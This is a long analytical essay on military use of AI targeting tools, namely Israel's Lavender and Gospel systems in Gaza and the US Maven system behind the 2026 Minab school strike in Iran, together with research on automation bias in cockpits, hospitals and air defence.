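Several observers put more weight on the military's choices than on rushed approvals. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Steven Feldstein, who researches AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, said that the IDF appeared to have relaxed its limits on civilian casualties, and that the software's speed and doubtful accuracy then raised the death toll further. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from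 the British defence think tank RUSI, argued about nine months into the war that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, though the same tools could have improved its targeting.

A limit also depends on an accurate count of civilians. A soldier told the Post how his unit estimated the danger to civilians in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software divided the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. For example, in a district of 10,000 residents with 2,000 connected phones, the result would be 20 per cent, low enough for a green light. But if every phone owner had one child at home without a phone, the true figure would be 40 per cent. The soldier thought telephoning the residents would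 have been more accurate, but it would have taken far longer.

B. defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, an argument the roboticist Ronald Arkin might recognise. But he also said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, which presumably includes the people who chose the cut-off.

### Lawful strikes in large numbers

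*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) sets out a different argument, based on the volume of attacks, which Shereshevsky developed with Yuval Shany, a fellow legal scholar. It would apply even if Lavender never made a mistake and every strike were lawful. The law of war doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and attack everything the law would allow. Software that finds targets quickly weakens that last restraint, and the law has no rule to replace it.

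In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose a strike on each target would kill two civilians, and a military lawyer rightly considers every strike proportionate. The human-led process would lead to 200 civilian deaths a year and the AI system to 36,500. The lawyer never has a reason to object, because proportionality applies to one attack at a time.

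The Israeli military has made even larger claims. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that it had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase. But Israel attacked 3,400 targets in Gaza in 2008, which would have taken 68 years to find at 50 a year, so Kochavi must have been comparing a slow year in peacetime with a busy week of war.

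Figures that +972 Magazine collected on attacks in Gaza show a smaller change.

| War | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier wars, and it lasted. Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023, the target bank ran low again, but two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the Gospel refilled it and the bombing continued without a break. This is better evidence for the argument from volume than Kochavi's boast, because a shortage of targets had stopped earlier campaigns but did not stop this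 one.

If E. is right that the army stopped striking junior militants to save bombs, its supply of munitions limited those strikes more than its supply of names did. The Gospel's wartime output also can't explain the first days, when the military was still using a bank of targets it had built up over years. Half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were what it called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources said it attacked to put pressure on Hamas through the population. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army fighting a hated enemy in a city would cause much less destruction without the software. He found no automation bias in an experiment of his own, and he worries more about volume than about people deferring to machines.

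He and Shany consider, as one remedy, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal above a fixed number of civilian deaths, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that high value would be hard to define and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. In Gaza, officers treated a fixed number, "Collateral Damage 5", as permission to attack everything below it, and a fixed limit in law might have the same effect.

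### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war, because armies that use it will need more human judgement, along with better data. They separate two parts of a decision. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas. Judgement settles what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgement and data more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink.

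Lavender supports the argument that human judgement is important. Somebody has to decide whether a score of 80 is enough to kill someone, or whether killing a junior militant justifies killing the family upstairs, and the answer now applies to thousands of people at once. One source told +972 Magazine that he had once added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. Officers of fairly low rank could do this.

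An army may not supply the extra judgement that is needed, and before the war Unit 8200 had been moving away from relying on it. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, had written a book under a pen name. In it he called people a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets, and predicted that within five years AI could replace 80 per cent of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. According to The Washington Post, the unit cut Arabic specialists under his command and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

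The specialists would have been useful because some of the Arabic-language systems did not recognize key slang, according to an internal audit. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and at one stage the software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

Goldfarb and Lindsay warned that war often lacks the good data and clear judgement that AI needs, and they expected friction and controversy as armies tried to provide them. Some Israeli analysts spent hours on a target. But an army under pressure to produce targets has a reason to use less judgement just when it needs more, because careful people slow the work down and the harm from leaving them out falls mostly on the other side.

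### The duty to check

The law requires some of that checking. Before an attack, those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems can lead armies to breach this duty even though a person makes the final decision. They are most concerned about the combination of speed, the systems' errors and people's cognitive biases. B.'s story is a fair illustration. He and his colleagues checked Lavender's choices at first, came to trust it because it was usually right, and then stopped looking for its mistakes.

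*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the duty to verify targets into stages, using the reports about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as its example. An army must settle what legally makes someone a target, classify a particular person by that standard, and then identify and locate that person. A male voice on the phone does not establish that a civil defence worker is a lawful target, that a particular man is a fighter, or that he is the one who has just come home. Andersin (2025) notes that scholars still disagree about how far a commander may rely on AI for such findings.

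How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible". One of the officers who defended Lavender said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so one has to accept the software's margin of error. But the army chose how many attacks to make. The law doesn't oblige an army to attack lawful targets, so one that can't verify 37,000 people can limit its attacks to those it can verify. Otherwise an army could reduce its duty to check each target by producing more targets. Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) that AI now lets armies attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

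The IDF's earlier practice also counts against the officer's defence. Until the war began, the IDF required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm each of Lavender's predictions, so it had once thought that much checking feasible.

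## Iran, old data and the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target records listed the building as part of a naval base. In Gaza, the officer called B. might have caught some mistakes by spending more than 20 seconds on each man, but an officer who spent all night on the Minab file would still have found the building listed as part of a naval base, perhaps with a warning that the information was old.

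### What Maven does

The US military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the shortage of analysts that the software is meant to relieve. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones filmed more than trained people could watch, and some footage went unseen. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery.

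Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies the American unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a direction of attack and munitions. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

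Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, summarize documents for Maven. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if officers have time to look only at the points the software has picked out.

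Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, has said that Maven cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. It now draws on more than 179 data feeds.

The war began at about the lower of those rates. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. The monthly total works out to about 430 a day, almost exactly Israel's average in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs the war, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

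Wahlquist's figures give a rough idea of how such a pace could cut the time for checking. If 2,000 people worked around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, they could spend 48 person-hours on each target. Twenty people could spend only 29 minutes on each, or less than six minutes if there were 5,000 targets a day. But Wahlquist works for the company that sells the software, and his numbers don't describe the staff who prepared the strikes on Iran. Many of the first day's targets also came from lists that the military had compiled over years, so some of the checking should have happened long before the war.

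Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified fewer than 30 per cent. Those figures are a reason to worry about how well it identifies moving targets and camouflaged vehicles, but the published accounts of Minab trace the mistake to a database.

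### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so public accounts of the strike rely on satellite images, letters from Congress and what officials have told reporters, mostly anonymously.

In 2013 the building stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated the two. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt and the walls were coloured blue and pink.

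The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets for the American military, still listed the building as a military site. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. GAO's *Defense Intelligence*, an audit by Congress's watchdog, had listed technical and operational risks to MARS, including some the DIA had identified itself.

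Reviewers looked at the building several more times without changing the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. The Decoder reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and playground were already there. Newer images would have helped, but anyone not already expecting a naval base may well have recognized a school in the old ones.

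The DIA passed its label to Central Command, where officers used it to create the coordinates for the missiles. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against current satellite imagery. Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly showed that the old intelligence needed to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN. Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

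Other checks may have failed or never taken place. Albergotti's sources said that people normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new images if something seems odd. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for that comparison. American doctrine also includes an optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it isn't clear whether Central Command vetted this target.

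Staff who specialise in preventing civilian deaths might have asked what else was on the block, but none of them reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut such staff by about 90 per cent across the Pentagon, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. These figures come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, as retold by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

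Commanders then approved the target along with hundreds of others. The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three hits on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second struck the prayer room. Other accounts describe two Tomahawk missiles, and in July an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown.

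### How many people died

The first tolls came from Iranian officials and state media, which CNN's Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore cited in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Amnesty International (2026) gave its own figure on 18 March. The Minab prosecutor later issued a final count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down by group. Airwars spent months matching names to open sources, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

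| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 168 | more than 100 |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, identified by name | 157 | 123 |

The last two counts are the best supported, because both break the total down and they agree almost exactly. The number 168 appears once as a count of children and once as a count of all the dead, so somebody may have confused the two early on. American politicians kept using the higher total. In July, Senator Adam Schiff's office still referred to roughly 175 dead, though it put the number of children at about 120.

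The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the place a girls' school. The adults killed included 26 teachers and seven parents. Airwars (2026) also records at least 95 wounded.

### From AI to human error and back

President Trump at first blamed Iran, whose munitions he called very inaccurate. Many other people suspected AI. In Lawfare's view, speculation turned to Claude because the strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) repeated a local outlet's interview with a Pentagon logistics programmer, who said that use of a system built on Claude had grown there during the previous twelve months. That is weak evidence that Claude played a part in this strike. CBS News could not verify that anyone had used Claude for it.

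On 11 March, The New York Times reported that the military's own inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated data was the cause. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described the mistake as a common human error. A week later Albergotti, writing for Semafor, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

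The Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* criticized the focus on a chatbot, arguing that the targeting system was Maven and that the fault lay in a database nobody had updated. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attributed the strike to faulty historical data.

Bloomberg's investigation in September returned attention to AI's role in the strike. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told its reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", leaves out the other three causes. According to his retelling, Maven had helped staff cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information about Minab, but it didn't.

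This is consistent with what officials said in March. They were asked where the wrong label came from, and it came from people. The later finding concerns why nobody caught the label before the launch. The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that software did issue warnings. Maven and the target-development platform may be separate programs, only one of which issues alerts. Or the alerts may have flagged only that the data were old, while staff expected Maven to detect that the data were wrong. Outsiders can't settle this without the review itself.

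That same month, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to Crust News, the mission thought that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", which matters because an honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. Amnesty had already concluded in March that the United States broke the law by failing to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed to the duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

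An officer from outside Central Command submitted the Pentagon's investigation in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. It has officially said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base next door.

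### Why "human or AI" is a poor question

In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site and ordered the strike. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. No AI was involved, so old records can lead an army to bomb the wrong building even without Maven.

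But the comparison only partly clears the software. The planners of the Belgrade strike assumed the CIA had checked, while some officers apparently relied on Maven to do so before Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The DIA, asked about its databases, pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. If all these accounts are accurate, the officers expected Maven to catch a stale record, but Palantir thought that was the officers' job.

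Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As far as anyone knows, a human did make the final decision at Minab, but that did not protect the children. The person who gave the final approval decided to attack a naval compound, an ordinary target in war, and a database entry from before the fence went up still listed the school as part of the compound. Asking whether a human or an AI made the decision misses this earlier error in the data.

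The people involved at each step had different information and different power to change the outcome. The analyst in 2019 knew about the school, but the note went into a tool that could not alter the target list. Later reviewers could have had the entry corrected, but apparently did not see the note. The officer who approved the strike could have refused it, but had no reason to unless the alerts appeared on the same screen. The senior commanders who bypassed the alerts didn't know there was a school, but they knew the information was old and could have left the targets with the oldest data off the first day's list. The base at Minab was a building complex, so waiting a day would not have lost the target.

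Although the decision was spread over many steps, responsibility can still be traced to a particular choice by particular people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, and in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

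The pace of the strikes is also part of the explanation, though it is unclear how much Maven contributed to that pace. Software that prepares a strike in minutes makes it possible to order 1,000 in a day, but no one has to order that many. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. He also thinks operators now have so little time to review each target that mistakes are certain. A few more minutes reviewing the same file would not have saved the school, but a day spent on fresh satellite images probably would have.

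### When software merges the records

A source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake at Minab had happened. One database entry had the wrong label, and the correction was in another tool. Feldstein also worries that machines now do so much of the work of combining intelligence into recommendations that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. Manson says the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

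Language models could make this worse. Suppose an old entry calls a building a naval facility, and four later reports copy the label without anyone looking at the building again. An officer who opens all five can see that they rest on one observation from 2013. A model that summarises them may write that five reports identify the site as naval, which is accurate but badly misleading. If the model is part of an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, the summary may go straight into a ranked list of targets, each already matched with a weapon and an aircraft. The person who then reviews the target may not see the date of the original observation.

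The Minab strike also provides a good argument for using software in targeting. The correction did not reach the target list because nobody had merged the records. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, and software that read all of them could have put the 2019 note beside the old label. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag odd cases for a person to examine. The Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents.

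Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the software does when records disagree. It can show the officer both "naval facility, 2013" and "school, 2019" and let her decide. If it instead picks the official database's entry because it is official, it makes the decision for her, and her screen looks the same as it would for a target nobody doubts. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

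### More checks by the same system

Central Command has changed its procedures since February, partly by using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian or military use. The command has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

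Palantir says the new functions look for inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan reads this as a fix for the gap that the company denied responsibility for. The new functions are weak evidence of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as ordered, but they show that such a check was technically possible within months of the strike.

The changes would probably catch another school with a painted playground and a listing online. They don't fix the original fault, because Maven can't correct the military's official databases. Pentagon officials also stress that it doesn't add or remove targets by itself, so a person has to act on each warning. Before Minab, the people in charge set warnings aside. If the new version flags one target in ten, a first day like 28 February would produce 100 flags. Resolving them would take analysts and time, and commanders would have to accept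 a shorter target list. The reports on the overhaul don't say that a flag now stops a strike until somebody has resolved it.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. The American military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and the third is a full study of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. For Minab, analysts finished the first two within a week. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead at once. They said the Pentagon feared another embarrassing assessment after the DIA had contradicted Trump about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Central Command let only a handful of officers read what the people involved in the strike had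 told investigators, while other commanders went on choosing targets in Iran.

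## Why people defer to machine advice

If, as reported, officers relied on Maven to catch the outdated record at Minab, they missed a problem because the machine didn't warn them, which psychologists call an error of omission. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire in it. Both are forms of automation bias. Psychologists learned much of what they know about it in flight simulators, and later in hospitals.

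### Attention, effort and blame

People who supervise a reliable machine have little to do, so their attention moves elsewhere. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that in 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An officer who reviews targets while answering a radio faces the same competing demands.

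Checking also takes effort, and most of the time it turns up nothing. To verify Anton's score of seven, the captain would have to go through his calls, contacts and movements, which is the work the software was supposed to save her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people prescribing medicines checked less when software was helping them. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

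People may also defer to the machine because it feels safer for their careers. If the captain rejects Anton's file and he turns out to be carrying rocket parts, she has to explain why she overruled a system that had processed months of his calls. If she approves it and he was carrying flour, she can point to the seven. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have less evidence for it than for wandering attention or the wish to save effort.

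### The cockpit experiments

In a 1992 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

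Mosier later studied the problem with the psychologist Linda Skitka. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft and defined the bias as using a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. The experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than the novices.

The most detailed figures come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, for which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the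 map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have exposed each mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The overall results would not have revealed this problem, because students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it.

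These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, which gives some support to the idea that people defer to avoid blame. But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes, and handing over a task is not quite the same as escaping blame.

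Skitka also asked whether people who follow bad advice see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges gave conflicting information about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't check it.

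*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which some participants followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as failing to consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as knowing of that evidence and deferring to the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence. The captain who hears the translator's doubts about Anton's message but follows the score shows the strong form. Skitka's students had an easier choice than the captain because somebody had told them how far to trust each source.

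### Accurate aids and current AI

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Researchers had long believed that the bias arose only when people were doing several things at once. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group looks more like one of these diagnoses than like watching a gauge, so relieving an officer of other duties might not be enough to prevent the bias. The evidence is patchy, since few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

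Lyell and Coiera also reported that people become more prone to automation bias when an aid is more accurate (cited in Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*). Users come to trust an aid that is nearly always right, and then stop checking its output. B., the Israeli officer, described something similar with Lavender.

In an experiment, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe for invented patients, each with a list of medicines, one of them dangerous. Without alerts, the students missed the danger in 49 per cent of cases. Correct alerts reduced that to 8 per cent. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead, the students missed the danger in 78 per cent of cases and withheld the safe medicine in 64 per cent, although the researchers had told them always to check the alerts against a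 drug reference built into the program. Longer cases and interruptions made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to software mostly because they are mentally overloaded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed the bias when the model was wrong. Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI has misled them. In a study of difficult eye cases that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes, AI support raised clinicians' confidence even when it had led them from a right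 answer to a wrong one.

Some evidence suggests that people defer to machines no more than to human experts. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who gave people the same numerical prediction and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more often in any of the studies, and civil servants followed it less. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be ordinary deference to expert advice.

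Automation bias can occur even when AI makes people much more accurate. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the mistakes the clinicians made with AI to automation bias.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

The US Army and Navy have run very similar air-defence systems with opposite attitudes to the software. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can label them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and have an automatic firing mode.

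Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues add that training relied on rote drills and that Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy targets and killed three airmen. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had noticed that some displays were incorrect but complied anyway. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It faulted the displays, the software and the Army's whole approach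 to operating the system.

The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and expected them to decide for themselves. In 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when its crew saw an aircraft on radar. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

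The crew were expecting an attack and reported one, in effect overriding correct data. This was probably not algorithm aversion in the usual sense. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, so they can hardly have considered it and rejected it.

Two cases are too few to establish which service had the safer policy, but they suggest that "trust the machine less" is poor general advice. It might have saved the three airmen but would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. Distrust of the equipment can even make a crew quicker to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct reply.

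Both crews needed calibrated trust, or trust that matches how often a system is right. This is hard to achieve in combat, as it was for the officers who had to judge false nuclear alarms. It also requires someone to have measured the system's accuracy under the conditions in which people will use it.

### What a good reviewer lets through

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong targets and 95 of the 950 right ones. She approves the other 875, of which 20 are wrong. Her review has cut the share of wrong targets from 5 per cent to 2.3 per cent, so it is not a mere formality.

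Her record may look worse to her commander, because she was mistaken in 95 of the 125 cases where she disagreed with the software. A commander who audits only her rejections could well tell her to reject less, and if she complies, more than 20 wrong strikes will pass.

The number of recommendations matters as much as her skill:

| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong strikes |
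|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0% (no review) | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 96% | 20 |

At 10,000 recommendations, the same careful review lets through 200 wrong strikes, four times as many as if the army had attacked all of the first 1,000 targets without review. If the extra work tires or hurries the reviewer so that she catches only one wrong target in five, the number rises to 400. To get back to 20 wrong strikes, she would have to catch 480 of the 500 wrong targets. The students in Skitka's experiment caught about 35 per cent of their aid's wrong instructions, even though they had perfect instruments to check them against.

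Better software could help more than a better reviewer. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and the reviewer had grown so trusting that she caught just two, eight wrong strikes would pass instead of 20. The accuracy that encourages automation bias can therefore reduce total harm, as long as the army doesn't respond by attacking far more targets. The calculation also leaves out errors of omission. If the software fails to flag a school beside a valid target, the reviewer may not know to check for one.

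### Which remedies work

Skitka tried several remedies on another 144 students. Their errors did not fall significantly when they flew in pairs instead of alone, saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or heard beforehand that they must verify everything. A lesson on automation bias that explained both kinds of error did help. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but the lesson did not reduce errors of omission.

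Automation bias persisted in Skitka's two-person crews, and a parallel study with pilots found the same. This is a problem for armies that rely on a second person's approval. Skitka's co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as monitor the flight, but a second officer in a targeting cell is likely to be busy too.

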